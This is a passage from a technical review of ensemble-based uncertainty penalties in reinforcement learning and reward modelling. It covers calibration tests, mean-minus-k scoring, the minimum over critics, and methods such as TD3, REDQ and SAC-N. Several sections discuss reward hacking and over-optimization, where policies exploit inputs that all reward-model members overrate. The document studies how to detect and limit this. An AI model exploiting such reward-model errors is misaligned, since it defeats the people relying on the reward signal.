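*RewardUQ* (2026), which compares uncertainty methods for reward models, comes close to such a test. It covers four designs: 20 small networks on top of one frozen language model, 8 low-rank adapters, 20 random dropout patterns, and a single Bayesian output layer. The language models are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, though the adapters and dropout were tested only on models up to 4 billion. The researchers chose the settings on UltraFeedback, a set of about 62,000 training comparisons, and tested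 on RewardBench, so there is some distribution shift.

Each design gives an upper and a lower bound for every score. For the 20 small networks, the bounds are the mean plus and minus two sample standard deviations (dividing by N − 1). The method combines draft A's upper bound with draft B's lower bound to get the highest plausible probability that people prefer A to B. It then groups the comparisons by this probability and measures the bound error, which is how far the observed frequency lies outside the bound. For the models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the bound error was below 0.01 for all designs, while the calibration error of the predicted probabilities was below 0.1. Over all models and training sets, the bound error was typically below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the small networks on the generic 32-billion-parameter model.

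Wide bounds make it easy to achieve a small bound error. If two drafts have the same mean score and a disagreement of 0.5 each, the bounds on the preference probability are 0.12 and 0.88, and few observed frequencies fall outside that range. *RewardUQ* therefore also counts a comparison as confident if the two drafts' score intervals don't overlap, and scores a design higher for being confident when right and unsure when wrong. No design had the best score in every case. The choice of language model mattered more than the choice of design, and the frozen designs did much better on models that had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The study did not train any policy against these reward models, so it doesn't show whether the bounds stay accurate under optimization.

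### Error after setting aside the most uncertain inputs

This test removes the 10% of inputs with the most disagreement, then the next 10%, and so on, and computes the average error of the rest each time. If 100 held-out doses have an average error of 1.0 and the 20 with the most disagreement average 3.0, the other 80 average 0.5. For comparison, removing 20 at random would leave the average at about 1.0, and removing the 20 with the largest errors would give the lowest possible average.

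This test tolerates noisier labels because it averages over many inputs. For a reward model, one human preference per pair is enough if you measure how often the model picks the preferred draft. A flat or rising curve means that disagreement doesn't track error. A curve that falls at first and then levels off well above zero suggests that the members share some errors, such as the double dose in the earlier example, which would be among the last inputs removed.

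### Whether one larger network would do as well

The three tests show whether disagreement is informative, but a signal that takes less compute may hold the same information. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) examined this for image classifiers in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* They trained five copies of each network design, with ten designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, and tested them on ordinary and shifted images. The variance between members was higher on shifted images, as expected. But a single classifier's probabilities also express uncertainty, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability. Among images with the same average single-network uncertainty, the variance on ordinary and shifted data was almost the same, differing by a few percentage points at most.

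Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four ordinary networks with one network four times as wide. The average squared error of the members' probabilities exceeds the ensemble's by exactly the members' variance, so disagreement measures how much ensembling improves on the members' average error. The ensemble and the wide network improved on a single ordinary network for largely the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on ordinary images and 0.76 on shifted ones. Abe and colleagues conclude that disagreement estimates how much a larger network would improve the prediction, and they advise caution in reading it as epistemic uncertainty.

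Theory has since supported them in a simplified setting. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) studies networks in which only the last layer is trained and there are more random features than training examples. It proves that an infinite ensemble of such networks makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide network, and that the variance among members is the expected squared difference between one member's prediction and the wide network's. If the features are Gaussian, this variance is proportional to the predictive variance of a Gaussian process, a standard measure of uncertainty. That result depends on the Gaussian assumption, which the paper drops because common features violate it.

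*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) shows a related effect in an ensemble whose members are random forests. As each forest gets more trees, the disagreement between forests shrinks towards zero. If large networks behave like averages over many smaller ones, their disagreement will also shrink as they grow, but the errors they share will remain. A k tuned on small members would then be too low for large ones.

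These findings weaken the interpretation of disagreement more than its use in a penalty. A critic outputs a single number without a probability, so it lacks the single-network uncertainty that Abe and colleagues used as a control. A larger critic might be more accurate, but its output doesn't show which scores to lower. If disagreement marks the inputs that a larger network would predict better, it marks real errors. The objection is more serious for reward models, since a single model already gives a preference probability. Anyone testing an ensemble of reward models should check whether disagreement still predicts error among pairs with similar predicted probabilities.

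### Testing again on the optimized policy

An ensemble can pass every test before optimization and fail afterwards, because the tests sample inputs by how common they are, while optimization favors inputs with high scores. Suppose one draft in a thousand contains a phrase that all members overrate by the same large amount. A held-out set of 500 drafts has a 61% chance of containing no such draft, and one or two would barely change the results. But if a program generates 1,000 drafts and keeps the one with the highest penalized score, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains the phrase, and the program will probably keep a draft that does. Because the penalty removes drafts that only some members overrate, the drafts left at the top are more likely to be ones that all members overrate. Reward hacking does persist with ensembles of language reward models.

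Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, show how much the choice of test data can matter. They compared an ensemble of five ordinary low-rank adapters with one of five adapters trained to differ more. On held-out comparisons of summaries, both ensembles had an accuracy of 0.697, with calibration errors of 0.480 and 0.481. They then trained a policy against each ensemble and measured disagreement (calculated with a divisor of N) on the policy's own outputs as its KL divergence from the starting model grew. With the ordinary adapters, disagreement rose steeply up to a divergence of about 50, which made it hard to tell good outputs from the over-optimized ones that appeared between 50 and 100. With the more varied adapters, it rose gradually over the whole range.

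A researcher can repeat the tests as follows.

1. Before training a policy, generate many outputs for each prompt, keep the one with the highest penalized score, and label it. This imitates optimization at little cost.
2. During training, save the policy at several distances from its starting point and sample new outputs from each version on the same prompts.
3. Have people or the gold model label these outputs, and keep the labels out of the members' training data.
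4. Run the three tests separately for each version. Also plot the average signed error, which is the ensemble's mean minus the true value, next to the average disagreement.
5. If the signed error rises while disagreement stays flat, the policy has found inputs on which the members are jointly too high. Stop at an earlier version, or add the new labels to the training data, retrain the members and collect fresh labels for the next test.

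For reward models that score comparisons, the signed error again has to be computed from differences between outputs, such as the optimized policy's output and the starting model's output for the same prompt.

Without a simulator, we can't run this procedure on a critic trained on hospital records. The closest substitute is to hold out a group of doses that physicians prescribed, train the ensemble members and a policy without them, and run the tests on the held-out doses that this policy would choose. The limits already noted for recorded totals still apply. The result applies to triple doses only to the extent that the critic's errors on them resemble its errors on the held-out doses.

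## The mean minus k standard deviations

The simplest way to turn the members' predictions into one cautious score is

score = m − k·s,

where m is the mean of the N predictions, s is their disagreement and k is the penalty coefficient. For the five critics that valued the triple dose at 5, 7, 8, 9 and 11, m is 8 and s is 2, or 2.24 with division by N − 1. With k = 1.5, the score is 5.0 with division by N and 4.6 with division by N − 1. To keep the same penalty after switching from N to N − 1, multiply k by √((N − 1)/N), which is 0.71 for two members and 0.89 for five.

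Both m and s are in units of reward, so k has no units. It sets how much higher the mean must be to offset greater disagreement. At k = 1.5, a dose with one more point of disagreement needs a mean 1.5 points higher to get the same score.

### When k corresponds to a probability

Under some conditions k also has a statistical meaning. The true value then lies above m − 1.64s in 95% of cases, above m − 1.28s in 90% and above m − 2.33s in 99%. This reading requires four things:

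- The errors of the ensemble mean follow a Gaussian distribution.
- They average zero, so the members share no overestimate.
- Their standard deviation equals s.
- Nobody picked the option because it scored highly.

Coverage tests on held-out data check the first three together. If the errors aren't Gaussian, the same k guarantees less coverage. *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025) makes the common assumption that critic errors are sub-Gaussian, which roughly means that large errors are no more likely than under a Gaussian of width σ. The probability of an overestimate larger than kσ is then at most e^(−k²/2). At k = 1.64 this guarantees only 74% coverage. Guaranteeing 95% takes k = 2.45, or k = 4.36 if we know only the standard deviation of the errors.

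The last condition fails whenever a program maximises the score. Suppose ten doses are equally good and each has its own independent, perfectly calibrated Gaussian error of the same size. With k = 1.64, the bound for any one dose holds 95% of the time, but the bound for the highest-scoring dose holds only 60% of the time. All ten bounds hold at once with 95% probability when k = 2.57.

### What caution costs and what it prevents

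Suppose option A has a mean of 10 and a disagreement of 1, and option B has a mean of 12 and a disagreement of 4. Their scores are 10 − k and 12 − 4k, so the program chooses B when k is below 2/3 and A when k is above 2/3. In general, the choice flips where k equals the difference in means divided by the difference in disagreement.

Either choice can be wrong. If A is worth exactly 10, the losses depend on B's true value as follows.

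| True value of B | Loss from choosing B | Loss from choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 2 |
| 16 | 0 | 6 |
| 20 | 0 | 10 |

Now suppose both options have independent Gaussian errors that average zero, with standard deviations equal to their disagreement. B is then the better option 69% of the time. Compared with always choosing the better option, choosing B loses 0.83 points on average and choosing A loses 2.83, a difference equal to the 2 points between their means. So if the means are unbiased, k = 0 gives the best average result, and any k above 2/3 selects A here, which loses 2 points on average relative to B.

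Subtracting a penalty helps when the means are too high, and the overestimates are larger where disagreement is larger. If each mean is too high by one standard deviation, A is worth 9 on average and B is worth 8, which are exactly their scores with k = 1. This suggests that k should match the average overestimate, measured in standard deviations, among the options that the program is likely to choose. That interpretation is more useful than the Gaussian one. Real overestimates are unlikely to be the same multiple of disagreement everywhere, so a single k can only be a compromise.

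*Noisy-Space Policy Gradient for Diffusion Policies in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its pessimistic critics did best with moderate coefficients and that very small or very large ones could hurt, although a broad range worked. With the online method in *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026), the score on a simulated swimmer fell from 103.7 without pessimism to 70.0 at a coefficient of 0.25 and 45.9 at 0.5. That penalty uses aleatoric uncertainty instead of disagreement, so its coefficients aren't values of k, but the results show that pessimism can be purely harmful on some tasks.

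### Setting k to zero or below

With k = 0 the score is the plain mean. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that the mean doesn't stop a policy from exploiting one member that is badly wrong. If four members give an output a value of 7 and the fifth gives it 17, the mean is 9 and the standard deviation, dividing by N, is 4. This output scores higher than one with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 0.2 until k reaches about 0.26.

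A negative k gives the bonus for disagreement that exploration methods use. At k = −1, option A scores 11 and option B scores 16. Pacchiano, Ball and colleagues (2020) explain in *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that optimistic estimates have to exceed the true values to encourage exploration, but not by so much that they become inaccurate. They found this inaccuracy to be a much bigger problem with deep networks than in tasks small enough to list every state in a table.

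### Optimistic Actor-Critic

In *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019) used one ensemble with both positive and negative k. They started from Soft Actor-Critic, an online method that trains two critics and scores each action by the lower of their values. For two values, the standard deviation s, computed by dividing by N, is half the gap between them, so the lower value is exactly the mean minus one standard deviation.

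The policy in Soft Actor-Critic is a Gaussian distribution over actions. Training moves it towards the peak of the pessimistic score and narrows it there. If the peak is an error, trying actions further away could reveal this, but a narrow policy rarely tries them. Ciosek and colleagues call this pessimistic underexploration and show an instance on a simulated four-legged robot. The policy also tries actions equally often on both sides of its average, although earlier versions have probably explored the side it came from.

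Their method computes m and s from the same two critics and uses three values of k. They tuned two of these values separately for one and for four training updates per action.

| Use of the score | k, one update per action | k, four updates per action |
|---|---|---|
| Training targets for the critics | 1 | 1 |
| Score that the policy learns to maximise | 3.65 | 2.54 |
| Score that guides exploration | −4.66 | −4.36 |

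Before each action, the program shifts the policy's average action in a direction that raises the optimistic score, then draws an action from the shifted distribution. A limit on the KL divergence from the learned policy sets the length of the shift, so k affects only its direction. The optimistic score never enters a training target, which keeps it from causing runaway overestimates. It influences the critics only through the actions the program tries.

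On a simulated humanoid with four updates per action, Optimistic Actor-Critic scored 5,033 and Soft Actor-Critic scored 4,586, with 90% confidence intervals of ±147 and ±117. Ciosek and colleagues did not tune the method on this robot, but they used a slightly different update rate for the target networks. The method did somewhat better than Soft Actor-Critic on the four-legged robot and about the same on a two-legged walker. They also ran a version that shifted the policy towards the pessimistic score, to isolate the effect of optimism. This version did worse on the humanoid, but the difference was small or absent on the other tasks.

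If k = −4.66 is read as a Gaussian quantile, the true value should exceed the bound in about two cases in a million. Two critics that share their training targets don't provide enough evidence for that probability. The values of k came from an automatic search that ran each setting once, and they probably compensate for disagreement that is much smaller than the actual error.

Later methods change parts of this design. *Off-policy Reinforcement Learning with Optimistic Exploration and Distribution Correction* (2021) removes the KL limit and instead corrects the policy's training for the mismatch with the exploratory data. *Improving Actor-Critic Training with Steerable Action-Value Approximation Errors* (2024) allows separate levels of pessimism or optimism for the critic and the policy, because the right balance varies between tasks and during training. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism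 for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies both optimism and pessimism to a dynamics model. A program trains against a simulated adversary, and it chooses its own policy under the most favourable dynamics within a set number of standard deviations of the model's prediction, and the adversary's policy under the least favourable.

### Subtracting the variance instead

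Coste and colleagues subtract the variance, which gives the score m − λs². The variance weight λ depends on the units of reward. For options A and B, the scores are 10 − λ and 12 − 16λ, and the choice flips at λ = 0.133. If we multiply every reward and prediction by ten, the means become 100 and 120, the standard deviations 10 and 40, and the variances 100 and 1,600. The choice then flips at λ = 0.0133, a tenth of the previous value, while the flip for k stays at 2/3.

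This only changes the units. If someone instead retrained the members on rewards ten times larger and their disagreement stayed the same, as the theory of wide networks predicts, k and λ would both have to be ten times larger.

The variance penalty also hardly affects inputs on which the members nearly agree, but is very severe where they differ widely. Since λs² equals (λs)·s, subtracting the variance is like using a k that grows with the disagreement s. With λ = 0.5 and k = 1, the two penalties are equal at a disagreement of 2. At 0.2, the variance penalty is 0.02 instead of 0.2, and at 4 it is 8 instead of 4.

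Subtracting λ times the variance can even push the score below every member's prediction. Hahami and colleagues note that no weighting of the members' predictions could justify such a score. For the triple dose, λ = 1 gives a score of 4, although the lowest critic's prediction is 5. Subtracting k standard deviations also puts the score below 5 once k exceeds 1.5.

Converting a published λ to k requires knowing the ensemble members' standard deviation on each output. Coste and colleagues got their best results with λ = 0.5 when they picked the highest-scoring of many outputs, but that corresponds to k = 0.5 only for outputs where the standard deviation is 1. Hahami and colleagues derive λ from the KL coefficient, which is in units of reward, so their λ adjusts when those units change.

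### How noisy the penalty is with few members

If the members' predictions are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution, their sample variance, computed with N − 1 in the denominator, has a relative standard error of √(2/(N − 1)), which is 71% for five members. The relative error of the standard deviation is about 34%, but the formula multiplies the error in the standard deviation by k.

The table shows, in multiples of the true spread, how much the whole score would vary if someone retrained the ensemble with new random seeds. The last column gives the k needed for 95% coverage if the true value is distributed like one more member's prediction. All figures use standard deviations calculated by dividing by N − 1.

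| Members | Relative error of the variance | Error of the score, k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 4 | k for 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 141% | 0.71 | 0.93 | 2.51 | 7.73 |
| 5 | 71% | 0.45 | 0.56 | 1.44 | 2.34 |
| 10 | 47% | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.98 | 1.92 |
| 20 | 32% | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 1.77 |

With five members, the score at k = 1 is only a little noisier than the mean alone, but at k = 4 it is about three times as noisy, and much of the ranking between similar options is then due to chance.

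Maximising the score makes this worse, because it selects options whose measured disagreement happens to be low. With five members, about 9% of options show less than half their true spread, so among ten independent options there is a 61% chance that at least one does. At k = 4, the penalty on such an option is too small by at least twice its true spread. A large k can therefore bring back the selection effect that the penalty is meant to counter, now through errors in s rather than m. Raising k further doesn't help with this, but adding members does.

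### Dividing by the uncertainty

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposes dividing the mean by a term that grows with uncertainty. With the settings in the main tests, the score is

score = m / (1 + s + h),

where s is the disagreement among five critics and h is the standard deviation of three annotators' ratings, both dividing by N − 1. If h is zero, option A scores 10/2 = 5 and option B scores 12/5 = 2.4.

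Singha argues that subtraction can turn a positive value negative, and that setting negative results to zero leaves all very uncertain options tied. The reciprocal avoids both problems. But the plain formula m − k·s keeps negative results as they are, so it doesn't create these ties.

Worse, the reciprocal rewards uncertainty when values are negative. A dose with a mean of −10 and a disagreement of 4 scores −2, while a dose with a mean of −5 and a disagreement of 0.2 scores −4.2, so the program picks the worse and less certain dose. Singha's proof that uncertainty lowers the score assumes a positive mean. Adding a constant to every value can also change the ranking, so the formula is unsuitable for reward models trained on comparisons, because their scores have no fixed zero.

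The tests used small grids in which trap squares give an attractive but false reward. On a ten-by-ten grid, the method visited traps 274 times in the last 100 episodes, compared with 4,290 for an ordinary Q-learning network. The test design accounts for part of this difference, because one simulated annotator was five times noisier at the traps than elsewhere, so h marked them. An ablation that removed the annotators' term is more informative about ensembles. Disagreement alone reduced trap visits from 16.2 to 4, and the full method reduced them to about 0.

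The method may avoid traps without completing the task. On a six-by-six grid, its average true return was −4.0, better than the −19.8 of ordinary Q-learning. But each step reduces the return by 0.1 and an episode lasts at most 40 steps, so a program that wandered until time ran out would also get −4.0. The reported observed return of 9.1 is hard to reconcile with that explanation, since it is close to what a program would get by walking directly to the goal.

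Singha compares the reciprocal with linear subtraction only through formulas and a plotted curve, so the tests don't show which of the two trains a better policy. The reciprocal's weight on uncertainty also needs tuning. Singha reports occasional returns to the traps when it was below the default of 2, and too little exploration when it was above 10.

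## The minimum over the ensemble and its Gaussian approximation

The minimum rule has no penalty coefficient k to choose, because the number of ensemble members N sets the size of the penalty. For Gaussian predictions, a statistical formula converts N to an equivalent k.

### The lower of two critics

The rule became common in reinforcement learning through TD3, an online method for continuous actions such as the forces on a robot's joints. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) first tested existing fixes for overestimation. Taking values from a delayed copy of the critic did little, because the policy changes so slowly that the copy and the original stay almost the same. Training two separate critics, each supplying the other's targets, worked better but still produced overestimates. The critics learn from the same stored data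 and from each other's predictions, so their errors aren't independent, and in some states the critic that should correct the other gives the higher value.

TD3 therefore trains both critics on the lower of their two values:

target = reward + γ · min(Q₁, Q₂).

Here γ is the discount factor, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the critics' values for the policy's next action. Fujimoto and colleagues call this clipped double Q-learning. The target is never higher than Q₁ alone would give. It may be too low, but they consider underestimation much less harmful than overestimation, because the policy avoids actions with low values and so doesn't spread the error. They also note that the expected minimum falls as the variance of the predictions rises, so the rule favours states whose value estimates have low variance. TD3 trains its policy to maximise only the first critic, whereas Soft Actor-Critic uses the minimum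 for the policy too. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 thesis, builds on TD3.

Underestimating values can hurt learning more than overestimating them. In *Maxmin Q-learning*, Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020) built a small task with two opening moves. One ends the episode with a reward of 0, and the other leads to eight actions with very noisy rewards. When those rewards were positive on average, ordinary Q-learning found the best policy fastest, because its overestimates led it to the noisy actions. Double Q-learning, which underestimates, settled on a worse policy. When the average was negative, Double Q-learning was fastest.

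### More members, or a random few of them

Maxmin Q-learning extends the rule to N members. It takes the lowest of the N predictions for each action, then the highest of those minimums. Lan and colleagues calculate the average error of that value when all actions are equally good and the prediction errors are independent and uniform between −τ and τ. With ten actions, their formula gives these errors before discounting.

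| Members | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in multiples of τ | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.00 | −0.15 | −0.50 |

Four members cancel the overestimate almost exactly. With only two actions, two members are already slightly too many, giving an average error of −0.07. The best N therefore depends on the number of actions, which can't be counted when actions are continuous.

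A larger N also makes the estimate steadier, so N controls both how pessimistic the estimate is and how much it varies. REDQ, the method introduced in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021), separates these effects by training N critics but taking the minimum over a random subset of M critics at each update. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that REDQ with N = M = 2 is close to clipped double Q-learning. If the critics are interchangeable, the average penalty depends only on M, so increasing N with M fixed makes the average over many draws more precise without making it more pessimistic.

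The five critics from the earlier example gave the triple dose values of 5, 7, 8, 9 and 11. The minimum over all five is 5, but the lower of two randomly chosen critics averages 6.6. For the usual dose, the two figures are 6.7 and 6.86. The usual dose therefore scores higher under both rules, by 1.7 with the minimum over all five and by 0.26 with the lower of two.

The lower of two numbers is their mean minus half the gap between them, so the average of the lower value over all pairs of critics is the ensemble mean minus half the average gap. *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning* (Cetin and Celiktutan, 2023) subtracts a multiple of that average gap. A multiplier of 0.5 extends the two-critic penalty to any N without changing its expected size.

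### From N to a number of standard deviations

Suppose the members' predictions for one option are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Write member i's prediction as μ + σZᵢ, where Zᵢ is a standard Gaussian draw. The lowest prediction is μ plus σ times the lowest Zᵢ. A Gaussian is symmetric, so the lowest of N draws lies as far below zero on average as the highest lies above it. Call that distance c(N). Then

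expected minimum = μ − c(N)·σ.

The minimum rule therefore acts on average like subtracting k = c(N) true standard deviations. The exact value is the average of the highest draw,

c(N) = ∫ z · N · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(N−1) dz,

where φ is the standard Gaussian density and Φ its cumulative distribution function. The integral gives 1/√π ≈ 0.564 for two members and 3/(2√π) ≈ 0.846 for three, the same figures as in the optimizer's curse.

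A shortcut avoids the integral. Applying Φ to the draws makes them uniform between 0 and 1, and the highest of N uniform draws averages N/(N + 1). Applying the inverse of Φ to that average gives only 0.43 for two members, because the inverse curves upwards in that range. A small adjustment corrects most of the error:

c(N) ≈ Φ⁻¹((N − π/8) / (N − π/4 + 1)).

*Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) uses this formula and credits a 1982 article by Royston on expected normal order statistics. Statisticians usually credit the form to Blom, who recommended the constant 3/8 in 1958. Some attribute π/8 to Elfving, though this is less certain. The choice of constant hardly matters, since with two members 3/8 gives 0.59 and π/8 gives 0.60.

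| Members | c(N), approximate | c(N), exact | Average penalty in measured deviations | Largest possible penalty in measured deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 1.19 | 1.16 | 1.38 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.56 | 1.54 | 1.67 | 3.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.28 | 7.00 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 2.53 | 9.95 |
| 500 | 3.03 | 3.04 | 3.04 | 22.34 |

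The last two columns use the standard deviation of the N predictions, calculated with N in the denominator. The approximation is about 6% too high for two members and very close for ten or more.

The penalty grows slowly with the number of members. Going from 10 members to 500 only doubles it, and reaching k = 4 would take roughly 19,000. The rule also can't produce a penalty between 0 (one member) and 0.56 (two members).

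Small changes in N can still change a decision. In the previous section, option A had a mean of 10 and a deviation of 1, and option B had a mean of 12 and a deviation of 4. If these are the true μ and σ, the preferred option changes from B to A as k rises past 2/3, which lies between c(2) and c(3). The expected minimum favors B with two members, at 9.74 against 9.44 for A, but favors A with three, at 9.15 against 8.61 for B. These are averages over many ensembles. Any one ensemble of two is almost as likely to favor A as B, because the lower of B's two predictions has a standard deviation of 3.3.

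The minimum is also a noisier score than the mean minus a multiple of the measured standard deviation, because it depends directly on one member. With ten Gaussian members and the same average penalty for both scores, the minimum varies by 0.59 true standard deviations from one retrained ensemble to the next, and the other score varies by 0.48.

### Why two members give both 1 and 0.56

The lower of two values, such as those from Soft Actor-Critic's two critics, always equals their mean minus one measured standard deviation (dividing by N), whatever their distribution. However, the table gives 0.56 for the same rule.

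The two figures use different units. With division by N, the measured deviation of two predictions is half the gap between them, which for two Gaussian draws averages σ/√π, or 0.56 of the true deviation σ. With division by N − 1, the minimum corresponds to k = 0.71. The same rule can therefore have a k of 1, 0.71 or 0.56, so a published k is hard to interpret without knowing which deviation it multiplies.

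Cetin and Celiktutan derive related averages in their appendix, but two constants there need correcting. They put the average gap between two Gaussian draws at 2σ/π, but it is 2σ/√π. With the multiple of 0.5, their figure would make the two-critic penalty 0.32σ instead of 0.56σ. They also use N degrees of freedom for the measured deviation instead of N − 1, which makes its average too large, at 0.63σ for two members. After both corrections, their main point still holds that the average gap doesn't depend on N, whereas the average deviation with division by N does.

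### When subtraction goes below every member

The table's last column follows from a short proof. Let d be the distance from the mean down to the lowest member. Deviations from a mean sum to zero, so the other N − 1 members lie above the mean by a total of d. Their squared deviations are smallest when they share that total equally, and then add up to d²/(N − 1). The sum of all N squared deviations is Ns², where s is the measured deviation. Hence

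Ns² ≥ d² + d²/(N − 1), which gives d ≤ s·√(N − 1).

The lowest member is never more than √(N − 1) measured standard deviations below the mean, a limit of 1 for two members and 2 for five. If k is larger than this limit, the score is below every member's prediction whenever the members disagree. With k = 4, this happens for every ensemble of up to 16 members. Ciosek and colleagues trained their policy with k = 3.65 on two critics, so it maximised a score that was below both critics' predictions whenever they disagreed.

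A score below every member's estimate isn't necessarily too low. If the members share an overestimate, the true value may also be below all their estimates, and the minimum rule can't give a score lower than the lowest of them.

The chance that the minimum is too high also depends on how the members relate to the true value. If each member independently has an even chance of being too high, all N are too high with probability 1/2^N, or about 3% for five members. If the true value instead behaves like one more draw from the members' distribution, the probability is 1/(N + 1), so 95% coverage requires 19 members. Neither result requires a Gaussian distribution. But if a shared overestimate gives each of five otherwise independent members an 84% chance of being too high, all five are too high 42% of the time.

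### Members with correlated errors

Critics trained on the same records share some of their errors. Suppose the predictions of any two members have a correlation of ρ across repeated training runs. Each error then consists of a part common to all members, with standard deviation σ√ρ, and an independent part, with standard deviation σ√(1 − ρ). The common part moves every member equally and averages zero, so it doesn't change the average gap between the mean and the minimum. Only the independent part contributes:

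expected minimum = μ − c(N)·√(1 − ρ)·σ.

At ρ = 0.75, the penalty is half as large as it is with independent members. Ten members then give a penalty of 0.77σ, which is less than three independent members give, and it would take nearly 600 to match ten independent members. At ρ = 0.9, ten members give 0.49σ, less than two independent members give.

Measured disagreement shrinks by the same factor, so the problem can't be detected from the ensemble's spread. Both rules then penalise too little. With subtraction, someone can raise k but can't tell from the predictions by how much. Under the minimum rule, the only remedy is to add members or make them more independent. Using one minimum as the training target for every critic also correlates their errors, which Ghasemipour and colleagues identify as a weakness of the method.

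### Skewed predictions and single outliers

The shape of the distribution's lower tail affects the conversion from N to k most when N is large. The table compares four distributions, each with a standard deviation of 1. The two skewed ones are exponential, one with its long tail toward high values and the other with its long tail toward low values.

| Members | Uniform | Gaussian | Long tail of high predictions | Long tail of low predictions |
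|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 1.16 | 0.80 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 1.42 | 1.54 | 0.90 | 1.93 |
| 100 | 1.70 | 2.51 | 0.99 | 4.19 |
| 500 | 1.73 | 3.04 | 1.00 | 5.79 |

Taking the minimum over 500 members subtracts between 1 and 5.8 standard deviations from the mean, depending on the shape of the distribution of predictions, whereas with two members the shape barely affects the amount subtracted. If the predictions have a long upper tail, the minimum soon reaches a lower limit, and adding more members barely changes it.

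A single faulty member can change the minimum greatly or not at all. In the earlier example, four members gave an output a value of 7 and the fifth gave it 17. The high outlier doesn't affect the minimum, which is 7, but the mean minus one deviation is 5. Suppose instead that nine critics value a dose at 7 and a tenth has failed and gives −50. The minimum is then −50, and the mean minus one deviation is −15.8. The minimum rule protects well against a policy that exploits one overoptimistic member, but a low value from any single member can cause a good option to be rejected. If each member had an independent 1% chance of such a failure, at least one would fail on about 10% of inputs with ten members and on 99% with 500.

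### From two critics to five hundred

Early offline methods borrowed the two-critic rule to supplement other safeguards. *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) tested one, two and four critics on simulated robots while also penalising the policy for departing from the recorded behaviour. One critic sometimes failed, and four were only marginally better than two. Those runs used a mixture of 75% of the lowest value and 25% of the highest, which halves the penalty for symmetric predictions. For independent Gaussian critics, the penalty with four would be only 0.51σ, slightly less than with the plain minimum of two. In a separate comparison with two critics, the plain minimum usually did slightly better than the mixture. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the effect of a large penalty.

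An and colleagues tested the minimum rule alone, with no term that keeps the policy near the data. Their method, SAC-N, is Soft Actor-Critic with N critics instead of two. The lowest of their values is both the training target and the score that the policy maximises. They compared SAC-N with CQL, which directly lowers the values of actions outside the data, on 18 D4RL datasets, six for each of three walking robots.

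To see whether the minimum penalised the right actions, they trained ten critics on one half-cheetah dataset. They measured the gap between the mean and the minimum for actions from the policy that had collected the data, and for actions chosen uniformly at random. The gap and the standard deviation were both much larger for the random actions throughout training, and the two were closely correlated, as the Gaussian formula predicts. Raising N increased the penalty on random actions relative to the penalty on the policy's actions.

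The average scores, on D4RL's usual scale, were as follows.

| Method | Average over 18 datasets |
|---|---|
| Soft Actor-Critic, two critics | 16.2 |
| Imitation of the recorded actions | 49.9 |
| CQL | 73.7 |
| SAC-N | 84.5 |
| EDAC | 85.2 |

The CQL figure comes from An and colleagues' rerun, which doesn't seem to have put CQL at a disadvantage. On the 15 datasets for which they list CQL's originally published scores, the rerun averages 70.2 and the published scores average 66.3. The comparison between two critics and many is better evidence about the minimum rule, because it changes mainly N. Adding critics did not help CQL in the same way. On a hopper dataset from a partly trained policy, CQL's score fell from 61.9 with 2 critics to 43.7 with 100.

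The N that SAC-N needed varied widely. An and colleagues used 10 critics for the half-cheetah, 20 for the two-legged walker (100 on its expert data), and 200 or 500 for the one-legged hopper. If the critics were independent and Gaussian, these values would correspond to k between 1.54 and 3.04. They chose N by comparing scores in the simulator, which an offline user can't do. Some of the large values were more than necessary, because they kept N similar across each robot's datasets, and five or fewer critics sufficed on datasets recorded over the course of a policy's training.

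Training with 500 critics takes only about twice as long as training with two, because the critics are small networks that run in parallel. With 500 critics, 1,000 training steps took 44.1 seconds, compared with 21.4 for two critics and 38.2 for CQL. Memory use rose from 1.3 GB with two critics to 5.1 GB with 500.

### Critics whose slopes point the same way

An and colleagues attribute the hopper's large N to the critics' gradients with respect to the action, which are the rates at which each critic's value changes with the action. Training makes the critics agree at recorded actions, so just outside the data their values differ only to the extent that their gradients differ.

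Suppose three critics all value the usual dose at 7, and their values rise by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 for each additional unit. At three units above the usual dose, they predict 9.7, 10.0 and 10.3. The minimum is 9.7, so the policy moves to the higher dose although no record supports it. If the slopes were −1, 0 and 1 instead, the predictions would be 4, 7 and 10, and the minimum of 4 would keep the policy at the usual dose.

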